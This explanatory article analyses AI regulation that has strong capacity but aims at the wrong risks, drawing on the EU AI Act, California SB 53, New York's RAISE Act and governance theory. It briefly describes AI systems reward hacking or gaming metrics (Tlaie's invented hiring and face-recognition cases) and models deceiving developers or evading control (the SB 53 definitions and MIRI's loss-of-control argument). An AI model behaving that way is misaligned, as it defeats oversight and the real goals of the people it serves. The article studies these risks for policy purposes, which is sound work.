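# Strong but misdirected AI governance: futures in which capable regulation aims at the wrong risks

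## How scenarios of AI's future are made, and what AI governance consists of

AI governance consists of the laws, agencies, technical standards and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. It is strong but misdirected when a government has the staff, legal powers and will to enforce its AI rules, but most of the effort goes to risks other than the ones that matter most by some stated standard. Most public argument is about how much AI governance there should be, which is a separate question. Misdirected governance matters to people who plan for the future of AI because they often work from a set of scenarios and are unlikely to prepare for a future that the set leaves out.

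### Scenario planning

A scenario describes one plausible future in enough detail to test a policy against it. Planners write several at once and make them deliberately different from each other. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, for use across British government. It states that they "are not predictions" and gives no estimate of how likely each one is. A set of scenarios can therefore be useful even if none of them comes true. For example, a civil servant with a draft policy on retraining office workers can check it against each of the five futures to find where it would fail.

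Scenario planners start from critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both highly important to the outcome and highly uncertain. They put important but predictable factors in the background of every scenario and leave out uncertain factors that matter little. They then turn each critical uncertainty into an axis by giving it two or more contrasting outcomes. The Government Office for Science's axis for AI capability in 2030 runs from systems that still struggle with long, open-ended tasks to systems that outperform experts in nearly all cognitive abilities.

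The simplest design crosses two axes to make a two-by-two matrix. For example, one axis might run from slow to fast progress in AI, and the other from a few companies controlling the best systems to many companies having them. Each of the four boxes is then a possible future. The matrix is easy to draw and remember, but it leaves out all other factors, and a subject like AI has many. Each additional two-ended axis doubles the number of combinations, so *n* axes give 2ⁿ futures. Five axes give 32 and nine give 512, which is too many narratives for people to read, and many of them would make no sense.

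Morphological analysis reduces the number of futures to consider. The analyst takes outcomes two at a time and asks whether both could hold in the same world, rather than judging whole futures. Five axes with two outcomes each form ten pairs of axes, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so there are forty such questions. If the answer to one is no, every future containing that combination is ruled out, which removes 8 of the 32, so a few firm exclusions shrink the set quickly.

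The Government Office for Science followed this procedure in 2023, with a group of more than 70 experts, for the first version of its scenarios. It chose five critical uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and gave each two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which produced the 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against every other left 13 combinations that were consistent, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update separated AI's effect on jobs from its adoption, making six uncertainties, and scored each from 1 to 5. The scores make the scenarios easy to compare. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both have a 1 for capability, but Slow Burn has a 4 for security and Open Frontier a 2, so similarly capable AI does limited damage in Slow Burn and is widely misused in Open Frontier.

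Experts dropped eight of the 13 futures, all of them coherent, because they judged the other five more useful to read about. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, is unusually open about such choices in its account of how it built *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Its team started with 25 parameters, kept nine, treated each as a yes-or-no question, and sorted the surviving combinations into roughly ten types. It excluded some futures as implausible. For example, it thought an AI arms race between the United States and China unlikely unless AI had first learned to automate AI research. But it also dropped futures in which powerful open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) circulate without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse seemed more relevant to policymakers. A scenario set thus reflects what its makers thought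 worth worrying about as well as what they thought possible. In both of these sets, governance varies mainly in the degree of international agreement.

### The instruments of AI governance

Governments have seven main instruments for AI, and most laws combine several of them.

- Disclosure rules oblige a company to publish or hand over information about its models, its safety practices or its accidents, and a regulator or public prosecutor can seek penalties from a company that stays silent or misleads.
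- Registration obliges a developer to file its identity and contact details with a government office, which can penalise anyone who operates without filing.
- Licensing makes the developer wait for permission, which a regulator can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw.
- An audit is a check by someone other than the developer, either a government inspector or an approved private body, and a regulator acts on what the auditor finds.
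- A ban forbids a practice or product outright, and regulators and courts enforce it with fines and orders to take the product off the market.
- Liability makes a company pay for harm after it has happened, and courts enforce it when injured people sue.
- Standards are technical specifications that expert committees write, and they usually bind no one until a law accepts them as proof of compliance, after which the regulator in charge of that law enforces them indirectly.

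Three laws show how these instruments work in combination: one from the European Union and two from American states.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers AI in general, unlike the American state laws, and sorts uses of AI by level of risk.

The top tier is banned uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The next tier is high-risk uses, which are lawful but carry duties. Two groups of uses are high-risk. Annex III of the Act covers sensitive applications, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as a component of a surgical robot. Providers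 of high-risk systems must manage risks such as bias, inaccuracy and vulnerability to attack, and must show that the system conforms before they sell it. In some cases an outside body must check that it does.

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and underlie chatbots. Their developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk", a category defined partly by training compute, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most other uses of AI.

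The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The dates below follow the amended law and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
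| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the bans and of the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that produces sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
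| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

In early December 2026, the bans, the transparency rules and the duties on general-purpose models are in force, but the high-risk rules on hiring, credit and schooling are not. When those rules take effect, they will mostly not apply to systems already on the market unless the provider significantly changes the design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

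The maximum fine for breaking the AI Act's newest ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and for failing to mark AI-generated output it is €15 million or 3% (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The July amendments also gave the AI Office detailed powers over the systems it supervises directly, which in general include those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its inspectors may enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and demand explanations, and it can fine a company that resists up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. When enforcement began in August, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator, which is fair as a description of its powers on paper. National enforcement is less consistent. 81 members of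 the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the new ban (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

### The frontier-model laws of California and New York

The two state laws are much narrower. They address catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which both laws identify by the computing power used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological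 or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover discrimination, fraud on an ordinary scale or loss of privacy.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers of any size have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and employees who suffer retaliation for raising concerns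 can sue, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains.

Under SB 53, a company chooses its own thresholds for danger, writes its own procedures and answers to the state for publishing them, following them and describing them truthfully. The law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has the same design. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file at a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and requires them to pay the cost of running the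 scheme. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, the limits were $10 million and $30 million before the legislature brought the law closer to California's.

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, although National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that some provisions start later. According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it will not take effect until 1 January 2027. Both laws face some federal hostility. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws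 that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard".

None of the three laws requires a developer to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier model. They differ a good deal in what they cover. The EU Act covers biased hiring tools, which California's SB 53 does not. Under SB 53, it is a reportable incident if a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

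### A strong regime that misses its target

In one hypothetical future, a country's AI authority has 900 staff in 2031, a secure budget and inspectors who can enter any company's offices. Every hiring tool on the market comes with a certified file several hundred pages long, and every chatbot carries the correct label. The authority issues fines on time, firms pay them, and its annual report accurately gives a compliance rate of 98%. The largest developers lend the authority experts to help draft its forms, and several smaller competitors have closed because they could not afford to fill them in. Hospitals have waited two years for approval of a diagnostic system that doctors abroad use daily. The authority examines a model for dangerous abilities only if its training used more computing power than a threshold parliament set in 2025. One developer has since built a model well below that threshold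 that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and inspectors have no legal grounds to ask about it.

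## The capacity of a regime and the aim of a regime

The imaginary authority with 900 staff is good at its work, but that work does nothing about the most dangerous model on the market. Describing the authority means judging both how capable it is and what it does with that capability. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether anyone can judge the first without the second.

### Fukuyama and Rothstein on governance and its ends

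In *What Is Governance?* (2013), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama defined governance as "a government's ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", whether or not the government is democratic. He separated the quality of governance from the ends it serves. In his terms, politicians are principals who set goals, and officials are agents who carry them out. Governance is about how well the officials do this, so a dictatorship can be well governed. He left democracy out of the definition because development agencies assume that democracy and good governance support each other, and nobody can test that assumption if the definition of one includes the other.

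If "strong AI governance" meant governance that makes AI safe, strong governance would make AI safe by definition, and no evidence could count against that claim. *What Is Quality of Government?* (Rothstein and Teorell, 2008) identified the same kind of circular definition in economics, where some researchers had defined good governance as governance that is good for growth.

Bo Rothstein objected to separating governance from its ends, because more capable agents make things worse when the goal is evil. In his example, as Fukuyama reports it, it would be strange to call a state well governed because its concentration camp guards are ruthlessly efficient, when guards who took bribes would at least let some prisoners live.

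Rothstein's own standard for good government is impartiality, meaning that officials who apply a law should consider nothing about a person except what the law specifies in advance. This standard does not rule out the camp guards, since, as Fukuyama notes, a guard who kills everyone he is ordered to kill is more impartial than one who spares people for money. Rothstein and Teorell also leave the content of policy out of their definition, because if experts decided in advance which policies were sound, voters and parties would have little left to decide. But they add that quality of government probably requires democracy as well, so a state with apartheid laws cannot rank highly however evenly its officials apply them. Their position thus excludes the vilest aims but not foolish ones, since an elected parliament that sends all its inspectors after a minor risk has broken no rule of political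 equality or impartiality.

Fukuyama answered the objection about camp guards by saying that once ends count, it is hard to know where to stop. People who opposed the invasion of Iraq, for example, might have to call the US military a low-quality organisation. He set the moral question aside and pointed to goals that virtually all governments share, such as education, health and public safety, for which it is enough to ask how well officials deliver. This works less well for AI. Nearly every government wants AI to be safe, but "safe" covers both biased hiring software and engineered pandemics, and governments disagree about how to divide inspectors between the two.

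He also conceded, in a parenthesis, that principals can set "self-undermining tasks" for their agents. For example, he thinks the American passenger railway Amtrak could be efficient and profitable if Congress did not also require it to serve sparsely populated areas. Better managers would not solve that problem, because it lies in the instructions. Better officials would not correct misdirected AI governance for the same reason, although they, unlike Amtrak's managers, can do everything the law asks of them.

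Fukuyama's separation is therefore worth keeping, provided that the ends get an assessment of their own.

### What capacity consists of

Fukuyama proposed measuring capacity by a government's resources and by how well trained its officials are. He rejected measuring it by results, because results depend on much besides government. Pupils' test scores, for example, depend more on their families and friends than on what the state puts into schools. Holt and Manning (2014), in *Fukuyama Is Right about Measuring State Quality*, contrast his view with that of Robert Rotberg and Craig Boardman, who would judge governments by what they achieve. Fukuyama's approach seems better for AI regulation. A year without an AI-assisted attack may be due to good regulation or luck, and an attack would not show whether the regulator lacked inspectors or had sent them elsewhere.

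An AI regulator's capacity consists mainly of staff, information rights, legal powers and sanctions.

Staff matter most where the subject is technical, and governments have trouble hiring them. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022. Information rights entitle the regulator to learn what a company knows about its own systems, such as test results and accidents. Legal powers let officials act on this information by entering premises, ordering changes or taking a product off the market. Sanctions penalize companies that refuse to comply. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with the law's heaviest duties, while the maximum under the EU AI Act is at least 7% of revenue.

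A regime that lacks one of these cannot easily make up for it with another. A right to see safety evaluations is of little use to an office where nobody can interpret them.

Capacity also varies within a government. Fukuyama cites a study that measured more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies separately, because a national average would have hidden the excellent ones. AI regulation in the United States is also divided among agencies. The Food and Drug Administration oversees medical AI, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) oversees hiring software, and the Department of Transportation oversees self-driving cars. Some capacity lies outside government. Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013) reported that several critics thought Fukuyama paid too little attention to private actors. Their criticism applies to AI governance, where private bodies carry out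 some of the EU's checks and late technical standards helped to delay its high-risk rules.

### Where to look for a regime's aim

A regime can have three different targets at once. The stated target is the risk that legislators name in speeches and preambles. The written target is the conduct that the rules require or forbid. The enforced target is what officials spend their time on and punish.

The written target differs from the stated one when the danger is hard to put into legal language. Legislators who are worried about dangerous models may write a rule about computing power, because a court can verify how much was used. The enforced target differs from the written one when some violations are much easier to prove than others. An inspector can document a missing label in an afternoon, but showing that a company's risk assessment is unsound may take a year and several expert witnesses.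 If managers judge inspectors by how many cases they close, the inspectors will look for missing labels.

Timing can also make a regime's enforced target narrower than its written one. The EU AI Act covers software that sorts job applicants and scores exams, but its duties for that software are not yet in force.

Officials may also substitute a target of their own. Fukuyama's examples are Imperial Germany before the First World War and Japan before the Second, where highly capable and independent military bureaucracies took over foreign policy from the politicians. He thinks the opposite fault, politicians restricting officials with detailed instructions, is the greater danger in capable states. In either case, a regime's budgets, staff hours, opened cases and fines are better evidence of its aim than its stated target. So is the work that companies do to comply, since many obey rules that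 no inspector has ever checked.

### Regulatory mismatch and value conflict

Guha and colleagues explain in more detail how good intentions lead to badly aimed rules. They take the term regulatory mismatch from Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1982 that regulation sometimes fails because the government has chosen the wrong tool for the problem. A rule is mismatched if complying with it is unlikely to reduce the harm it is meant to reduce. For example, a tax on AI computing is a poor fit for climate change, because emissions from a data centre do the same damage whatever its computers are working on. A general carbon tax would be a better fit.

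A technical setting can also hide a mismatch. Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation so that the result reveals little about any one person in the data. A parameter called ε (epsilon) controls how much the result can reveal. Leaving aside a small allowance for error, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, which is strong protection. If ε is 10, it is about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. A law that required differential privacy without limiting ε would let a company comply with either value. Guha and colleagues call such a requirement "mathematical window dressing".

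The best example in Guha, Lawrence and colleagues' policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) is the 80% rule in American employment. Under EEOC guidance, selecting a protected group at less than 80% of the majority group's rate is initial evidence of discrimination. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company, which hires 50 of the men and 35 of the women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the company fails the test, though it would have passed if it had hired 40 women. Many companies have made this ratio a target for their hiring software, and they commonly reach it by deleting information that correlates strongly with sex or race. If that information was also the best predictor of job performance, the software becomes worse at judging everyone, including the people the rule protects. The brief adds that an algorithm that strictly enforces the ratio may amount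 to a quota, which American discrimination law disfavours.

They do not measure how often either happens. Deleting the information may also be right, for instance if it predicted success only because past managers had favoured men. But the example does show the aim changing between the legislation and the software. The stated target was fair treatment, the guidance turned it into a ratio meant as initial evidence, and companies made that ratio a design goal.

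Value conflict is a separate problem, in which two rules each suit the harm they address but interfere with each other. To find out whether a system treats racial groups differently, an auditor needs to know people's race, but privacy law requires organisations to collect as little personal data as possible. When an executive order required US federal agencies to assess racial disparities in their programmes, 21 of 25 reported that data problems hindered the work. Stricter enforcement of the privacy rule makes the discrimination rule harder to carry out, so more capacity does not help, and somebody has to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

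### The EU AI Act as a badly specified AI system

The title of Guha and colleagues' article plays on the AI alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Tlaie (2024), in *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks*, took the comparison literally and examined the EU AI Act as if it were itself an advanced AI system. He applied four failures known from alignment research:

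- proxy gaming, where a system exploits a measurable stand-in for the goal
- reward hacking, where pushing up an imperfect score leads to poor results by the true one
- specification gaming, where behaviour satisfies the letter of an objective without the intended result
- goal drift, where a system's objectives move away from the original ones as its environment changes

In one of Tlaie's scenarios, a company builds a system to screen job applicants and tunes it to score well on accuracy and non-discrimination. The easiest way to raise the scores is to favour CVs with the expected keywords and layout, so the system passes but leads the employer to hire people who are good at writing CVs. In another, a face recognition system keeps its accuracy high by processing only clear images from well-lit, uncrowded places. Tlaie invented these cases to show what could go wrong, so they are not evidence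 that similar cases have occurred under the Act.

The analogy explains how full compliance and complete failure can occur together. It also suggests that trouble is likely wherever a rule rewards a measurable score and companies have strong commercial reasons to raise that score cheaply. A regulator could look for such cases before a law takes effect.

The analogy is inexact about who does the gaming. In the hiring case, the company and its software chase the score and the Act only supplies it, so the Act is more like the reward that engineers give an AI system than like the system. The Act also had no single designer whose intention it could miss. Hundreds of legislators voted for it for different reasons, and some wanted things that others opposed. Laws also have remedies that a scoring formula lacks. A judge can read a rule in light of its purpose, and a parliament can amend it, as the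 EU did in July 2026. But companies can lobby to change a law, whereas a system in training ordinarily cannot lobby its engineers for an easier reward.

### The capacity and aim matrix

Fukuyama plotted governments by their capacity and their officials' autonomy. Replacing autonomy with aim gives a different matrix, in which "priority risks" are those that matter most by the analyst's stated standard.

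| | Effort falls largely on priority risks | Effort falls largely on other risks |
|---|---|---|
| **High capacity** | Effective governance: skilled inspectors test the most dangerous systems and can stop them | Misdirected governance: skilled inspectors check labels and files while the most dangerous systems go untested |
| **Low capacity** | Weak governance: a few officials ask the right questions and cannot compel answers | Idle governance: a small office collects forms about minor risks, at little cost to anyone |

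Misdirected governance is the top right-hand box. "Largely" means more than half, and effort includes companies' compliance work as well as officials' hours. The standard has to be explicit because people disagree about which risks matter most, and the same regime may be misdirected by one standard but well aimed by another.

Weak and misdirected governance are easy to confuse from outside. Suppose that 45 of the 900 people in the imaginary authority work on the most dangerous models, and that 45 of the 50 staff in a neighbouring country's authority do the same. The priority risk gets equal attention in both countries. But the neighbour needs to hire, while the larger authority already has 855 people on other work and many companies filling in forms for them.

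Late governance aims at the right risk but arrives after some of the harm has occurred. The objection that New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027 concerns its timing rather than the risks it targets. Excessive governance also aims at the right risk, but its burden outweighs the reduction in risk, so the remedy is to regulate less. Regulating less under a misdirected regime would save money but leave the main danger unchanged.

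Critics of regulation often fail to separate a regime's capacity from its aim. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that policymakers should ask where a risk arises and whether a proposed rule targets that point. He thinks most of the worrying scenarios depend on who can use particular capabilities, so monitoring access to those capabilities would do more than certifying whole AI systems. This is an objection to what regulation targets, but he also objects to how much of it there is, warning that heavy oversight would slow the spread of defensive AI. A government could accept his point about access and still spend as much on enforcement as before.

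All regulation is imperfect, so a definition of misdirection that covered every flaw would be useless. A regime that spends a fifth of its effort on trivial matters, or sets a reporting deadline a few days too late, is imperfect but not misdirected. It can correct these faults without changing the work most of its staff do.

### Three hard cases

**A regulator handles one real risk well and ignores a larger one.** Whether this counts as misdirection depends on whether one judges the agency or the whole regime. The EEOC does nothing about biological weapons, but that does not make it misdirected, because they are another agency's job. The regime is misdirected if no other agency does that job and most of the country's effort to regulate AI goes into hiring software.

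The risks that matter most to a regime are the ones where its effort would prevent the most harm. These need not be the largest risks, because some large risks respond better to rules that have nothing to do with AI. Guha and colleagues suggest that controlling laboratories and suppliers of raw materials may prevent biological attacks more effectively than restricting language models. They supported this partly by showing that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as ChatGPT did in 2023. That comparison is now weak evidence because models are far more capable, but an attacker still needs materials and somewhere to work. An AI regulator that left this risk to a competent laboratory inspectorate would not be misdirected.

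A regime can become misdirected without any change in the law, because the definition concerns where effort falls now. The imaginary authority's computing threshold may have picked out every dangerous model in 2025, but by 2031 it misses one. Calling the regime misdirected does not mean that the legislators were careless. The label applies once the effort has settled on the old target and nobody with the power to move it is trying to, but not during a short lag when officials have noticed the gap and are closing it.

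**A rule helps by accident.** Suppose a law requires chatbot companies to keep records of conversations so that officials can investigate consumer fraud, and the police find that the same records help them catch people who are trying to make pathogens. A regime's aim here means what its rules and their enforcement in fact serve, so the benefit counts even though nobody planned it. If the benefit is large enough, the regime is not misdirected, but it is precarious. A company might start deleting every conversation that does not mention money. This would fully satisfy the fraud investigators, and no official would be responsible for noticing that the police had lost useful evidence.

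## Who decides which risks are the wrong ones

Whether governance is misdirected depends on which risks matter most, and people who work on AI policy have opposing views on that. California's SB 53, for example, covers a model that helps someone build a biological weapon but not one that rejects job applicants because of their race. People disagree about whether that choice is the law's main merit or its main fault.

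### Four opposed standards

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about large language models. Four of that paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected in a statement. Their argument has four steps:

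1. AI already harms people, and the harm comes from the people and companies that deploy automated systems.
2. The catastrophes in the letter depend on machines that do not exist.
3. Talk of those machines draws attention away from the people whom AI already harms.
4. Regulators should therefore concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

The first and last steps appear in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. The other two come from a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, where the four complain that hype "steers the discourse" toward imagined digital minds. They did support some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. Mitchell also told Reuters, in *AI experts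 disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The first step holds whether or not the others do. The second is weaker than it was in 2023 because models have become far more capable, although a capable model is not necessarily uncontrollable.

The opposite charge is that laws on present harms leave catastrophic risk ungoverned. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). The statement does not rank extinction above discrimination, so a signatory could also want strict rules on hiring software.

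Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, go much further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They expect companies to build systems smarter than the smartest humans soon, perhaps in the 2020s or 2030s. Because nobody yet knows how to control such systems, Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default outcome and think it would probably end in human extinction. They conclude that governments should build the technical and legal means to halt frontier AI development worldwide. They rate a lightly regulated future, much like the present, as high-risk for both loss of control and misuse. They are criticising weak governance, but their argument applies equally to a strict law on hiring software, because every company could obey that law and still build a system that nobody can control.

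The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks both groups would restrict AI needlessly. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" with texts by MIRI and DAIR. Andreessen argues that "everything good is downstream of growth", that only technology can sustain growth without limit, and that markets spread the gains to everyone. In his view, a rule that slows technology therefore makes people worse off, whatever danger it addresses. This is mostly an objection to excessive governance, but it also becomes an objection to misdirected governance if one counts stagnation as the greatest risk, since most AI law addresses other risks. He also claims that more technology can solve any material problem. Even if that were true, the solution might come too late to prevent permanent damage.

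Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject parts of all three positions. They ask whether a person takes seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether that person takes seriously the things that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. Many AI company leaders take only the first seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities. Others take only the second seriously, and want AI to fit existing professions and institutions as they are.

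Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An optimist predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. They agree with the sceptic about the trials, but want to know how to make drug testing faster. They favour reforming institutions and using many defences against AI risks besides aligning the models. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence. By their standard, a regime is misdirected if it puts most of its effort into restricting capabilities or into protecting existing organisations from change.

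Barnett and Scher doubt that societies can rely so heavily on defence, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to use than to defend against. Resilience also does not remove the need to set priorities. Stockpiling vaccines and retraining office workers both make a society more resilient, but they protect against different risks and compete for public money.

### Whether attention is a fixed quantity

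People who disagree about whether to prioritize present harms or catastrophic risk often assume that attention to one leaves less for the other. If they are right, a government has to move effort from one risk to another, but otherwise it can add what is missing without cutting its existing work.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this assumption. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned participants either to read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the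 *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The best evidence that they distract from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from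 no change. Participants in that experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

These results are evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias or job losses, but they are much weaker evidence about governments. A participant can give two risks nine points each, but a committee that uses its only free afternoon to discuss biological weapons can't also discuss hiring software. Participants also didn't have to divide a budget, assign staff or meet lobbyists. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open whether distraction affects institutional agendas, funding and regulators. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the evidence by treating the experiments as proof that the distraction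 claim "simply is not true".

Government attention to AI is not fixed over several years. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI hearings in the US Congress had 18 witnesses in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. American states passed fewer than 10 AI laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025. Alarm about catastrophe may have contributed to that growth, in which case it could have brought more attention to present harms too. But these totals cannot show what legislators would have done without that alarm.

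Time and money are more limited within a single year, and how much the two causes compete for them depends on how a government is organised. Under the EU AI Act, different bodies supervise general-purpose models and most hiring software, so employing a model tester in Brussels does not take an inspector away from Vienna. The EU gave practical reasons for postponing its rules on hiring, although the delay looks like distraction because its duties on general-purpose models went ahead.

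Public opinion may push legislators toward regulating present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a politician looking for votes would have more reason to regulate chatbots for teenagers than the training of frontier models.

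### What AI laws address

If either camp had taken over AI law, the risks that the laws address should show it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. For each of 24 risks, it counted how many documents mentioned the risk and how many set out detailed measures against it. The table shows eight of the 24.

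| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Unreliable performance | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals of its own | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Interactions among AI agents | 9 | 1 |

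Neither camp's priorities dominate. About as many documents cover dangerous capabilities in detail as cover discrimination, and security and reliability, which matter to both camps, are among the most common subjects. Few documents cover the risk that most worries MIRI, AI pursuing its own goals, but few cover AI's effect on jobs either.

The counts are only a rough guide. They include bills that never became law, and they give a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order. A language model classified the documents and, according to MIT's *Risk Subdomain*, which describes the underlying data, sometimes marked documents as covering risks they did not cover. The data also leave out most general laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer fraud, so they probably understate how much American law does about present harms.

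Enacted state laws lean more clearly toward present harms. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 new AI laws in 2025, of which 28 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or deploy AI. Only two of the 144, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were safety laws for frontier models. The pattern continued in 2026. Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that states had passed more than 100 further AI laws by 1 July. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that at least a dozen were about chatbots, far more than in any other category. A typical chatbot law is California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for conversations about suicide.

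A different choice of documents gives a different answer. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 AI governance instruments on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Alignment and control was the highest-scoring category, at 1.04, while economic and social risks scored close to zero. Franklin's set includes companies' own policies, and AI laboratories already work on alignment. Advocates in either camp can therefore find a count in which the other camp's risks get more attention.

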